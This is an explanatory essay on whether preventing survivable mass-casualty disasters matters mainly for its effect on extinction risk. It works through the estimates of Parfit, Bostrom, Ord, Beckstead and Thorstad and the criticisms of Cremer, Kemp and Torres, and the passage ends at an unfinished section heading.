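# Valuing the prevention of mass-casualty events mainly for its effect on extinction risk, and the objections

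## What are existential risks, mass-casualty events and existential risk factors?

An existential risk is a threat of human extinction, or of some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in *Existential Risks* (2002), and researchers now apply it to nuclear war, engineered pandemics, extreme climate change and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Some of these researchers argue that the main reason to prevent smaller disasters, which kill thousands or millions of people but which humanity survives, is that they could start a chain of events that ends in extinction. Critics reply that this reduces the people killed to a step in an argument about extinction.

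### Existential catastrophes, and catastrophes that humanity survives

An existential risk is a risk of an existential catastrophe, which Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, defines as either the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The word "premature" matters because humanity will die out at some point whatever anyone does, if only when the universe runs down. Bostrom also writes "intelligent life" rather than "the human species", since people could slowly evolve into something else, or change themselves into it, without anything bad happening.

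The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. *Are existential risks just about humanity?*, by Convergence Analysis, reproduces a passage in which he adds that his focus on humanity does not exclude the value of other animals or of whatever succeeds *Homo sapiens*. His book *The Precipice* (2020) sorts existential catastrophes into extinction, a permanent collapse of civilisation, and an "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilisation continues in a terrible form with little or no value.

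The last of these shows most clearly why existential catastrophe is a wider idea than extinction. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) gives the example of an oppressive regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the whole world, so that most people who ever live afterwards live badly. Nobody has to die for this to happen. If the regime fell after eighty years, it would not have been an existential catastrophe, however terrible it was, and Greaves notes that people living under it could not be sure whether it would last. When the Los Angeles Review of Books asked Ord for examples of existential catastrophe without extinction, he first described a world in which a large catastrophe had destroyed civilisation and ruined the environment.

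Extinction risk, the probability that humanity dies out, is therefore the main part of existential risk, but not all of it. People outside the field use the terms more loosely. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) says he uses the common abbreviation "x-risk" to mean only extinction caused by AI.

A mass-casualty event is a disaster that kills many people, from dozens to billions, and from which humanity recovers. The influenza pandemic that began in 1918 killed roughly 3 to 6 per cent of everyone alive but was not an existential catastrophe. In the terms of Bostrom's 2002 paper, it was "endurable" for humanity as a whole. Ord says the same of Covid-19, which he thinks may have killed more than 25 million people.

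Writers call the largest of these events global catastrophes but set different thresholds for them. *Extinction of the human species* (2025) gives two. Bostrom and a co-author proposed 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, and the Global Challenges Foundation uses the death of a tenth of the world's population. No death toll short of everyone marks the point at which a catastrophe becomes existential, so neither threshold does. According to a reference entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, a collapse of civilisation must be both global and irreversible to count as existential.

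### Parfit's three outcomes

Why should so much hang on whether humanity recovers? The best-known answer is a thought experiment on the last pages of *Reasons and Persons*, by the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984). He imagines three futures. In one there is peace, in another a nuclear war leaves only one person in a hundred alive, and in the last a nuclear war leaves no survivors at all.

Each outcome is worse than the one before, and Parfit asked which of the two differences is greater. By number of deaths, it is the first. With about eight billion people alive today, the first war would kill some 7.9 billion, and the second would kill another 80 million. Parfit supposed that most people would call the first difference greater, but he thought the second was "very much greater".

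His reason is the amount of time lost in the second gap. The Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If that whole possible history were a single day, everything so far would have taken a little over 0.4 seconds, counting five thousand years out of a billion. The second war would take away the rest of that day, which would still be ahead if the survivors of the first war rebuilt.

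Parfit expected two very different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians, who judge outcomes by the total happiness in them, would agree because extinction would enormously reduce the possible total. The other group cares little about sums of happiness and a great deal about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world. Its members would agree because extinction would prevent the highest achievements of these kinds, which lie in future centuries.

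The comparison depends on the survivors rebuilding. If the remaining 1 per cent never got beyond subsistence farming, the first war would be an existential catastrophe by both Bostrom's and Ord's definitions, and the difference in how bad the two wars are would shrink. Bostrom thinks people would probably recover even from a complete collapse, and says that anyone who predicts a permanent collapse should explain why people would not rebuild.

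Not everyone accepts the underlying value judgement either. As Greaves notes, it follows naturally from the view that the goodness of an outcome is the sum of the welfare of everyone who ever lives. The implications of "person-affecting" views are much less clear. Roughly, these views count an outcome as worse only if it is worse for somebody, and people who never exist cannot lose anything. Views that strongly prioritise relieving suffering over creating happiness are also less likely to imply that extinction is an enormous loss.

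### Existential risk factors

Parfit compared two wars, one of which would kill 80 million more people than the other and end humanity's future. His comparison doesn't connect extinction with a disaster that kills one person in a thousand, but Ord's idea of an existential risk factor does.

An existential risk factor is anything that raises the probability of an existential catastrophe, whether or not it could be one itself. Ord took the model from public health. Researchers who measure the global burden of disease sort ill health by its immediate cause, so that cancer goes in one column and heart attacks in another. They also ask a question that cuts across the columns: how much of all this ill health would vanish if nobody smoked? Smoking is not a disease, yet the question has an answer, and the answer is in the same units as the figures for the diseases. Ord asks the same about humanity's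 survival. Take the total probability of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years, imagine away one feature of the world, and see how far the total falls. The size of the fall is that feature's contribution:

contribution of a factor = (total existential risk as things stand) − (total existential risk without the factor)

Ord's chief example of an existential risk factor is war between great powers, like the two world wars. In an interview with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *#72*, an episode of the podcast of the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he put total existential risk over the century at one in six. He thought that guaranteeing no war between great powers in that time would remove about a tenth of this risk, because states would cooperate more and build fewer weapons. That reduction is one in sixty, or about 1.7 percentage points. Ord puts all natural risks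 combined, including asteroids and supervolcanoes, at no more than roughly one in 10,000 per century, so on his numbers great-power war adds more than a hundred times as much existential risk.

The contributions of different risk factors do not have to add up to the total risk, because factors overlap. If an arms race endangered humanity only by making war more likely, abolishing war would also remove the danger from the arms race, so adding the two contributions would count that danger twice. Existential security factors lower the risk, and Ord suggests that better education may be one. He also called the idea of risk and security factors "a dangerous observation", because nearly every good cause affects humanity's prospects somehow. He feared that people worried about extinction would drift into general good works instead of addressing neglected, specific dangers.

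These figures are judgements Ord made in 2020, and he presents them as rough. He revisited them in a February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*. His book had put the risk over the coming century at one in 1,000 each for climate change and nuclear war, one in 30 for engineered pandemics and one in 10 for AI that does not share human aims. In the talk he judged that the climate risk had fallen and the nuclear risk had risen, and he found no clear direction for pandemics or AI. He gave no new numbers because the old ones were rounded, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and he thought none had "moved that far". The book had also called a great-power war in the 2020s almost unthinkable. By 2024 Russia had invaded Ukraine, and Ord thought the nuclear powers were substantially closer to the brink than he had expected.

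### The escalation argument

Parfit's comparison and the idea of a risk factor can be combined into an argument about disasters that humanity would survive. An AI-assisted pandemic is a good test case. Ord observed in his 2024 talk that language models could make it easier for people with bad intentions to learn how to engineer and release a new pathogen. Very few people want to do this, but the more people who can, the more likely it is that one of them wants to. In the test case, a small group uses an AI system to build a virus that kills fifty million people over two years, and the world then recovers. The escalation argument for preventing such a pandemic is as follows.

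1. The pandemic would raise the probability that humanity later dies out. It might do so by weakening governments, by souring relations between states, or by using up the attention and money that other dangers need.
2. Extinction would be far worse than fifty million deaths, because it would also take away everything that could have come after.
3. When an event makes a worse one more likely, part of the value of preventing the first comes from the worse one: its badness multiplied by the change in its probability.
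4. The rise in probability in premise 1, multiplied by the loss in premise 2, comes to more than the badness of the fifty million deaths.
5. Therefore the main reason to prevent the pandemic is its effect on the probability of extinction.

In this argument, preventing a pandemic has two kinds of value. Its direct value comes from averting the deaths and suffering the pandemic would itself cause, and its escalation value comes from changing the probability of extinction. Premises 1 to 3 establish only that there is some escalation value, which many people who dislike the conclusion could accept. The claim that escalation value is the main value of prevention depends on premise 4, which relies on Bostrom's estimates of the size of the future.

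Premise 1 is a claim about how societies behave after disasters, and the evidence for it is thin. Ord's one-in-30 estimate for engineered pandemics does not support it, because that estimate concerns pandemics that themselves destroy humanity's future. Ord is also wary of stories in which one calamity leads to another. Two independent events that each have a one-in-100 chance will both happen only one time in 10,000, so a chain of disasters adds much to the total risk only if the first makes the second much more likely. Ord found it hard to make the numbers large when he discussed climate change leading to a pandemic, though he added that researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge think such indirect effects are much bigger than he does. His caution concerns how much of all existential risk comes from such chains, whereas the value of preventing a particular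 pandemic depends on how much risk it would add if it struck.

### Two ways for something to matter

The complaint against the argument also depends on the distinction between instrumental and final value. Something has instrumental value when it is useful for getting something else, and final value when it matters for its own sake. If a woman buys a train ticket to visit her brother, her time with him has final value, but the ticket has only instrumental value, because she would have no use for it if he moved in next door. Many things have both, such as a friendship with someone who also drives her to work every morning. She can rightly be glad of the lift, but the friend would have cause to be hurt on learning that it was the main reason for the friendship.

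The fifty million deaths can likewise be counted in two ways. The direct value counts them as losses in their own right, while the escalation value counts them for what follows from them, such as the emptied ministries and the mistrust between governments. Greaves similarly distinguishes a catastrophe from its after-effects. When people refer to the Boxing Day tsunami, they include the deaths it caused, while a pandemic such as Covid-19 also has educational and economic after-effects that last for years. She argues that most of the loss from an existential catastrophe lies outside the event itself, spread over the whole future that it spoils. According to the escalation argument, most of the case for stopping a survivable pandemic also lies in what happens afterwards.

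Someone can accept all this and still believe that each of the fifty million people had final value. But the conclusion makes the effect on extinction risk the main reason to prevent the pandemic, and the deaths themselves a secondary one. This raises the question of what the conclusion implies about the people who die.

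## How can the effect on extinction risk outweigh the deaths themselves?

The escalation argument compares the deaths a disaster would certainly cause with a small rise in the probability of extinction. The rise can outweigh the deaths only if extinction would mean the loss of far more lives than the eight billion people now alive. Bostrom estimated how many lives would be lost, and later writers use or dispute his estimate.

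### Bostrom's arithmetic

Bostrom takes Parfit's figure of a billion more habitable years on Earth and supposes that at least a billion people could live here sustainably throughout. That makes 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ lives of roughly a century each. He considers this figure conservative because it leaves out people living on other planets and any minds that might run on computers.

He then calculates the value of reducing existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point, which is a probability of one in a hundred million. He uses expected value, which is the size of a gain multiplied by its probability, so a one-in-ten chance of saving fifty people is worth five lives. One hundred-millionth of 10¹⁶ lives is a hundred million lives, so this reduction would do at least as much good as saving a hundred million people for certain.

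For this sum, Bostrom explicitly assumes that lives usually have positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life's value does not depend on when it is lived or whether the person exists yet. He calls this the simplest case and doesn't try to settle whether it is correct.

With computer-based minds included, his estimate rises to 10⁵² lives. Even if that figure has only a 1 per cent chance of being right, he argues, a cut in risk of one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. (His inputs in fact give a product ten billion times larger than that.)

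"One might consequently argue", he writes, that the effect of saving a billion lives on existential risk, "positive or negative", almost certainly matters more than the direct benefit of saving them. A billion is one ten-millionth of the 10¹⁶ lives at stake, so saving a billion people would only have to change existential risk by one in ten million for that effect to matter as much as the direct benefit. Ord's estimate for great-power war, one in sixty, is more than 150,000 times larger. It is hard to believe that an eighth of humanity could live or die without changing the risk by at least one in ten million in some direction.

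The direction of the effect also matters. For someone who thinks saving the billion is equally likely to raise or lower extinction risk by the same amount, the two possibilities cancel out, and the billion lives decide the matter. Bostrom's claim is about the size of the effect. The escalation argument also requires that disasters tend to raise the risk, and some might lower it.

### Maxipok

Bostrom's practical rule, which he calls maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He offers it to people acting out of an impersonal concern for humankind as a whole, which is a small part of most people's lives. He calls it a rule of thumb "at best", because there are clearly moral ends other than preventing existential catastrophe. It is meant to help people set priorities, since he thinks unrestricted altruism is too scarce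 to use on projects that feel good and achieve little.

Bostrom also distinguishes maxipok from the better-known maximin principle, which is to choose the action with the best worst case. No action can rule out extinction, so maximin would mean choosing whatever is most enjoyable if the world is about to end.

Used alone, maxipok ranks options by their effect on the probability of existential catastrophe, so deaths count only to the extent that they change it. If two pandemic programmes reduce existential risk by the same amount and the second also saves ten million people, maxipok ranks them equally. Bostrom's caveat that there are other moral ends leaves room to prefer the second programme for the lives it saves.

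### Adding the deaths to the escalation

A fuller sum keeps both parts. Let D be the number of deaths prevented, δ (delta) the rise in the probability of extinction that the event would cause, and L the number of lives lost in extinction. Then:

value of prevention = D + δL

D is the direct value and δL the escalation value, both counted in lives. This is crude because it omits injury, grief and everything else that survivors suffer. The calculation is also for a preventive measure that is certain to work. If the measure had only a 10 per cent chance of preventing the disaster, both values would shrink to a tenth and their ratio would stay the same.

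Suppose a disaster would kill ten million people and raise the probability of extinction by one in 10,000. I chose these figures for easy arithmetic, and they are not estimates of any real danger.

If L is the eight billion people alive today, the escalation value is 800,000 lives, about 7 per cent of the total of 10.8 million. Someone who counted this way would want to prevent the disaster mainly to save the ten million people it would kill directly.

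If L is 10¹⁶, the escalation value is a trillion lives, over 99.99 per cent of the total. The ten million deaths make up about 0.001 per cent.

The two parts are equal when δ is D divided by L. If L is eight billion, the break-even δ for the ten-million-death disaster is 1 in 800, the proportion of humanity that the disaster kills. The same holds for a disaster of any size as long as L counts only people alive now, so one that killed 5 per cent of humanity would have to raise the probability of extinction by more than five percentage points for escalation to be the larger part. If L is 10¹⁶, the break-even δ for the ten-million-death disaster falls to one in a billion. Nobody could measure an effect that small, or show that a real disaster's effect was smaller.

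Two people can agree on everything about the disaster, including how likely it is to lead to extinction, and still disagree about the main reason to prevent it. They may disagree about whether possible future people count, or about how many there would be. Someone who holds a person-affecting view, on which people who never exist lose nothing, may reasonably count extinction as a loss of about eight billion lives.

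People can also care about the future without counting future lives. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who thinks people owe some loyalty to the future of humanity as a shared project, much as they are committed to the projects of their own lives. This gives Adams a strong reason to oppose extinction, but it does not provide a value of L to put into the formula, so it does not prove that escalation outweighs ten million deaths.

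### Do near-term effects only break ties?

When L is 10¹⁶ or more, the deaths barely change the total. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, a 2019 working paper, the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argued more generally that in a wide class of decisions the best option is among those with the best effects on the very long run, by which they meant everything after the first 100 or even 1,000 years. They wrote that people evaluating actions could often ignore the earlier effects "in the first instance", and that short-run effects, which would include ten million deaths this year, "act as little more than tie-breakers".

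In the June 2021 version, Greaves and MacAskill dropped the tie-breaker sentence from their statement of the thesis. They also narrowed the thesis from a wide class of decisions to "the most important decision situations facing agents today", such as how a society spends money it could use for any purpose, or what career a person chooses. They added that their claims are only comparative. They believe that the available far-future benefits are many times larger than the near-future ones, but not that the near-future ones are small in absolute terms.

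The 2021 version describes the near term better, but its method is much the same. It still holds that, in these decisions, one can identify the near-best options by looking first at far-future effects alone.

Their example of pandemic spending shows how much the result depends on the number of future people. They put the risk of an extinction-level pandemic over the next century at about 1 in 22,000, and suppose that spending 250 billion dollars on health systems would reduce that risk by one hundredth. If the future holds 10²⁴ people, every 100 dollars spent adds 200 million future lives on average. If it holds 10¹⁴, their restricted estimate, the same 100 dollars adds 0.02 of a life. They calculate that 100 dollars spent on bed nets against malaria saves 0.025 of a life in the near future, slightly more than the pandemic spending adds on the restricted estimate. The comparison does not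 count people whom better health systems would save from ordinary epidemics.

The paper is now a chapter in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney have since argued that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of the thesis. They reach no firm conclusion on whether a more expansive form is more plausible.

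### Would a disaster that humanity survives raise the risk?

If L is large, a tiny δ is enough, but a large L is no evidence that δ is above zero. In a 2015 post for Open Philanthropy, which funds work on global catastrophes, Nick Beckstead tried to give a reason to think it is.

He was arguing with people who shared his view that the long-term future matters overwhelmingly. Many of them concluded that only disasters capable of killing everyone deserved much attention, because they expected humanity to recover from anything smaller. Bostrom takes a somewhat similar position in his 2013 paper, where he worries that money for research on existential risk might be diverted to catastrophes that carry little or no existential risk.

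Beckstead distinguished "level 1" events, which kill hundreds of millions of people, from "level 2" events, which cause extinction, and recommended a "dual focus" on both. For almost every danger he knew of, he thought a level 1 event was far more likely than extinction. He also thought there was some chance that civilisation would never fully recover from a level 1 event. Multiplying the probability of a level 1 event by the chance of no full recovery, he guessed that the threats the two kinds of event pose to humanity's long-term prospects are in "the same rough ballpark".

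Suppose, for illustration, that an extreme pandemic is fifty times as likely to kill hundreds of millions of people as to kill everyone, and that civilisation fails to recover from one in fifty of the pandemics that kill hundreds of millions. Then these smaller pandemics contribute as much to existential risk as the ones that kill everyone.

Beckstead thinks civilisation might not recover from a disaster, mainly because we know little about what caused its progress. Science, living standards and political freedom have made unprecedented advances over the last few centuries, and historians disagree about why. One of them, David Christian, told him that some very general features of industrialisation were more or less inevitable. The economic historian Joel Mokyr credited an unusual scientific culture in Europe, and argued that without it other countries would never have developed computers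 or antibiotics. If Mokyr is right, a disaster that destroyed such a culture might do lasting damage. Beckstead compares humanity to a sapling in the care of someone with hardly any experience of saplings, who could not be confident that it would still grow into a great redwood after losing 40 per cent of its branches.

He also describes more specific risks. If a disaster fell hardest on the few places that produce most new science, progress might stall for decades and leave people exposed to a second catastrophe. Authoritarian states might gain power relative to open ones. Wars between states might become more common, and with them secret weapons programmes like the Soviet one, which employed tens of thousands of researchers on biological weapons. Less careful people might then build advanced AI in a more violent world.

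The 1918 influenza and the two world wars each killed a few per cent of the world's population, and Beckstead thinks they mostly don't seem to have endangered progress. The Black Death killed a much larger share, between 17 and 45 per cent by the estimates he cites, but it came before rapid progress began. No industrial civilisation has been through a disaster on that scale. His argument is therefore strongest for events that kill hundreds of millions. It gives much less support for a sizeable δ in a disaster that kills ten million, about one person in 800.

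The Second World War is an example on the other side. Bostrom dates the first significant existential risks that people could influence to the first atomic bomb, which a wartime programme built in 1945. Nobody would have found the war's main effect on extinction risk by studying its death toll.

Beckstead thought AI might be an exception. Some people would probably survive a pandemic or nuclear war in remote places or bunkers, but he quoted Luke Muehlhauser, a former director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who said a superintelligent machine could seek those people out. Extinction from AI might therefore be about as likely as a smaller AI catastrophe, which would weaken the case for giving smaller ones equal attention. Beckstead was unsure about this, because he thought deliberate misuse of advanced AI was arguably more likely than extinction caused by a machine with the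 wrong goals. An AI-assisted pandemic is an example of such misuse.

Beckstead himself says that all of this is judgement. He calls the probability of a failed recovery highly uncertain and thinks recovery is significantly more likely than not. He also considered ways a catastrophe could improve humanity's prospects, for instance by prompting better preparation, and judged that they did not outweigh the damage.

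### How many lives would extinction cost?

The philosopher David Thorstad disputes the size of L. Bostrom assumes that once humanity survives this century, all 10¹⁶ lives will follow. But humanity would also have to survive the next century and the ten million after that. Thorstad's *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) recalculates the sum with a risk of extinction that recurs every century.

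If that risk is 20 per cent, the chance of surviving one century is 0.8, the chance of surviving two is 0.64, the chance of surviving three is 0.512, and so on. Added together, these chances come to four. Humanity can therefore expect four more centuries on average, in place of Bostrom's ten million. In general, with a constant risk r per century:

expected number of future centuries = (1 − r) / r

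Bostrom assumes Earth holds a billion people at a time, so four centuries would contain four billion lives, half the number of people alive today. The results below apply Thorstad's figures to the invented disaster, which kills ten million people and has a δ of one in 10,000.

| Extinction risk per century | Expected future lives (L) | Escalation value (δL) | Share of total value | Break-even δ |
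|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 4 billion | 400,000 | 4 per cent | 1 in 400 |
| 1 per cent | 100 billion | 10 million | 50 per cent | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1 per cent | 1 trillion | 100 million | 91 per cent | 1 in 100,000 |
| None for a billion years | 10¹⁶ | 1 trillion | over 99.99 per cent | 1 in a billion |

A larger population would raise L, but not by enough to restore Bostrom's result. With ten billion people alive at any one time and a 20 per cent risk, escalation makes up 29 per cent of the total.

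Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that high existential risk weakens the case for making its reduction the top priority, if the risk is going to stay high. People who think the risk is very high usually draw the opposite conclusion. But if the risk is the same in every century and every century is equally valuable, removing all of this century's extinction risk is worth exactly one extra century of human life, because the survivors still face the same danger in the next century.

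In one version of his model, the value of each century grows with the square of the time elapsed, perhaps because there are more people and they live better. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 4.5 times the value of the present century if the risk is 20 per cent, and about five million times if it is 0.02 per cent. Optimism about growth therefore greatly raises the value of reducing risk, but mainly when risk is already low.

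Falling birth rates almost everywhere give Thorstad a separate reason to doubt the large estimates of future population. He cites a projection by the economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears that only twenty to thirty billion more people will ever be born if current trends continue. Adding the living to the higher figure gives an L of about 38 billion, in which case escalation would make up a little over a quarter of the value of preventing the hypothetical disaster. Such long projections are fragile, and he suggests treating them with some doubt.

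In the same passage he cites Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden, who argue that medium-sized shocks such as wars and famines may reduce the number of future lives by an amount within one or two orders of magnitude of the loss from extinction. If so, survivable disasters could matter to the long-term future without making extinction more likely, because the dead would have had descendants, whom the formula D + δL does not count.

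The main reply to Thorstad is that risk may be high now and fall soon, an idea known as the time of perils. Bostrom gives some reasons to expect this. Once people live in many self-sustaining space colonies, no disaster confined to one planet can kill them all. There will also be fewer dangerous technologies left to discover, and a more advanced civilisation should be better at foreseeing trouble.

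Thorstad accepts that this could restore very large values, but only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk very low. He calculates the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20 to 18 per cent. If the danger lasts two centuries and risk then drops to 0.01 per cent per century, the cut is worth 160 centuries of human life. If the danger lasts twenty centuries, it is worth three. If it lasts fifty, it is worth a tenth of one century, because humanity is unlikely to reach the safe period even with the cut.

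Thorstad doubts that risk will fall so fast or so far. Settling other planets would protect people against asteroids, but on most estimates asteroids are a tiny part of the danger, and an engineered virus could travel with the settlers. He thinks that hopes of humanity growing wiser lack detail. Leopold Aschenbrenner has argued that richer societies will spend more on safety until the risk fades, but his model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas the risks that worry people most come from new technology. Thorstad leaves aside the idea that advanced AI might end the dangerous period by putting civilisation under a single entity able to manage the risks, saying that the questions it raises are too difficult to address in one paper. That is a large omission for anyone who expects such AI within decades.

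We would also need to be quite confident in the objection for it to change the result. L is an average over all possible futures, and Greaves and MacAskill note that the largest scenarios tend to dominate it, even when they are unlikely. In the invented example, escalation still accounts for more than half of the total unless Bostrom's billion-year future has a probability below one in 100,000. Thorstad's criticisms are good reasons to think that future improbable, but I doubt they justify a probability that low.

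A reader who thinks the ten million deaths are the main reason to prevent the disaster could instead reject the method by denying that a very small chance of a vast future should settle what to do now. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that their argument may depend on how one treats very small probabilities. Bostrom, in an endnote, calls the problem of "extremely small chances" unresolved.

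## What exactly do critics say is wrong with this?

Thorstad uses the same method with different numbers. Other critics object to how the method treats people who die in a disaster that humanity survives. Their objection, the devaluation charge, is that the study of existential risk gives such disasters too little weight, or the wrong kind. Two critiques from 2021 shaped the dispute. One was an academic paper by two researchers who themselves study catastrophes, and the other was a pair of magazine essays by a historian who had once written a book defending longtermism.

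### Cremer and Kemp on the field's definitions

In *Democratising Risk*, first released in 2021, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp (2024) welcome the academic study of human extinction but reject the outlook it began with. They call this outlook the "techno-utopian approach" and find it above all in Bostrom's early papers. It combines transhumanism, the view that there is value in exploring ways of living beyond the biologically human; total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of well-being; and strong longtermism, the thesis that Greaves and MacAskill defended. Cremer and Kemp describe the combination as an ideal type, so they don't claim that every writer in the field accepts all of it.

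Cremer and Kemp's objection starts with three definitions of existential catastrophe: Bostrom's, Ord's, and one based on the loss of a large fraction of expected value. They write that all three are "fixated on future value". On these definitions, they argue, the tragedy to avert is "not the suffering or loss of existing humans" but the loss of what might have come later.

Bostrom counts a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", roughly the highest feasible level of productivity and control over nature, as an existential catastrophe. These critics point out that, on that definition, a billion years of sustainable and fair living without major technological progress would belong in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. The war in Parfit's comparison that kills 99 per cent of humanity would not belong there if the survivors eventually rebuilt.

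Cremer and Kemp also object to the priority Bostrom gives existential risks when he advises altruists on spending. This "extreme prioritisation", they write, "downgrades the importance of addressing other global catastrophes". They doubt that anyone knows enough to sort catastrophes this way. Economists struggle to forecast national income a year ahead, and Cremer and Kemp consider whether a single global catastrophe could alter the course of history one of the great unanswered questions. They add that strong longtermists have no principled guidance about when to put living people first.

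Much of the paper is about who gets to decide. Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism, and infer that total utilitarians must be a small minority. They accept that a minority view may be correct, but they worry that a small and wealthy group could choose which risks everyone else runs.

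Cremer and Kemp would like researchers to study what makes catastrophes and extinction likely separately from the ethics of extinction. An epidemiologist could then estimate the danger from a new virus without first deciding what a future person's life is worth. People can also care a great deal about extinction for reasons unlike Bostrom's. Cremer and Kemp mention the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who argues that extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, not because it would prevent people from being born.

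### Torres and the disputed phrases

The historian Émile P. Torres writes much more angrily. *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (2021), in Current Affairs, begins with a remark by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has funded research on existential risk. Tallinn said that climate change would not be an existential risk unless there was a runaway scenario, in which warming feeds on itself. Torres traces this judgement to Bostrom and argues that, on a longtermist view, "we shouldn't be too concerned" even if a climate catastrophe killed billions of people, provided that enough of civilisation survived.

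Torres imagines Greaves and MacAskill in front of two buttons. The first saves a million living people. The second raises by one millionth of one percentage point the probability that 10¹⁴ people will one day exist. By the longtermists' own arithmetic, which is Bostrom's calculation with fewer future people, the buttons are equally good, so Greaves and MacAskill would have to flip a coin. In *Against longtermism* (2021), an essay in the online magazine Aeon, Torres writes that on the longtermist view, a climate disaster that cut the population by 75 per cent for two thousand years would be like a 90-year-old man having stubbed his toe when he was two.

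Torres wrote the comparison with a stubbed toe, but both essays also quote two phrases of Bostrom's that have become the best-known evidence for the charge. One comes from Bostrom's 2002 paper, where he lists disasters such as Chernobyl, the world wars, smallpox and AIDS, and says that people learned to manage such hazards by trial and error. He writes that they are tragic for those immediately affected, but that from the perspective of humankind as a whole even the worst are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". In the next sentence he explains that they haven't significantly changed the total of human suffering or happiness, or determined the long-term fate of the species.

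In the passage he is trying to show that humanity's old habits for dealing with danger are a poor guide to a danger that nobody would survive. Earlier in the paper he says that calling a risk endurable does not make it acceptable, and that a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade would be extremely horrible. But the sentence after the remark about ripples does not make his position look any kinder. Its claim about total suffering is plausible only if the total covers all of human history, and almost any atrocity looks small beside a sum that large.

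The other phrase comes from Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* (2009), in a passage that says existential catastrophes differ from other disasters because recovery is impossible. Bostrom writes that a disaster that destroyed global civilisation but allowed recovery would be "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind", a play on Neil Armstrong's words as he stepped onto the moon. He adds that the two kinds of disaster differ in quality, but that in our moral and practical attitudes "perhaps we should simply view both as unimaginably bad outcomes". In an endnote he asks how much worse an existential catastrophe would be than an event that killed 99 per cent of people and allowed recovery, and says only that the answer requires a theory of value.

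Note 32 of Bostrom's 2013 paper is more awkward for his defenders than his two famous phrases. In it he tentatively suggests caring less about smaller disasters as concern for existential risk grows. The phrases can be read as describing how a massacre looks from a great distance, but the note is about how much people should care. That makes it a better starting point than the "ripples" phrase for a critic who wants to show that Bostrom's outlook could reduce concern for ordinary victims.

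### The replies, and a rejoinder

Avital Balwit, in *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* (2021), accuses Torres of selective quotation. Torres quotes Bostrom's "misstep" remark without the sentence about unimaginably bad outcomes. Torres also quotes Bostrom as saying that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four", but omits the sentence's opening words, "for standard utilitarians". According to Balwit, Bostrom was working out what a particular moral theory implies, and is not a consequentialist himself.

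Balwit is right about both omissions, but her paraphrase, that Bostrom "immediately suggests" regarding both outcomes as unimaginably bad, drops his "perhaps". Torres replied that the words "unimaginably bad" play almost no role in Bostrom's thought, whereas existential risk and maxipok play a large one. Torres also said the criticism was aimed at a set of ideas, not at longtermists' private feelings, and pointed out that Balwit worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom ran.

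The rejoinder has some force. Bostrom's sentence about attitudes doesn't change his rankings. He also offers maxipok as a practical rule for altruists, so Balwit's remark that philosophy papers are not advice for everyday policy applies to only part of Bostrom's work. Still, Torres used the quotation as evidence of how Bostrom regards the destruction of civilisation, and Bostrom's next sentence is plainly evidence of that too.

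Haydn Belfield, who worked at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, gave a more conciliatory answer to an earlier short book by Torres that has "Mere Ripples" in its title. He agreed that many of the criticisms are effective against Bostrom, whose early writing he thought too fond of showing that the argument holds even on the most modest assumptions. He thought they were less effective against Ord's *The Precipice* or Greaves and MacAskill. Ord appeals to obligations to the past and the virtues of a civilisation as well as to sums of happiness. The argument doesn't depend on simulated minds, because there could be trillions of future people on Earth alone. It doesn't depend on tiny probabilities either. If existential risk this century is about one in six, as Ord estimates, Belfield thought the right policies could perhaps reduce it by 1 to 10 per cent.

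This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the whole field depends on Bostrom's estimate of 10⁵² lives. It is a weaker answer to Cremer and Kemp, who quote both Ord's and Bostrom's definitions and find the same focus on the future. Belfield himself disagreed with how Ord ranks climate change, nuclear weapons and the collapse of civilisation.

Torres has since broadened the criticism. The book *Human Extinction* is a history of the science and ethics of the subject, and in *Longtermism poses a real threat to humanity*, published in the New Statesman, Torres warned that MacAskill's utopian ideas could end in violent upheaval. In *Why Effective Altruism and "Longtermism" Are Toxic Ideologies*, a 2023 interview with Current Affairs, Torres criticises both movements. Torres later grouped them with transhumanism and several other currents of thought under the acronym TESCREAL. According to Asterisk's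 *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, the main argument that this group is dangerous relies on its members' fondness for wild thought experiments, including Bostrom's about very small reductions in extinction risk. The later work is mostly about what believers might do for the sake of a vast future, and the complaint about the victims of survivable disasters is still clearest in the two essays of 2021.

### Four complaints

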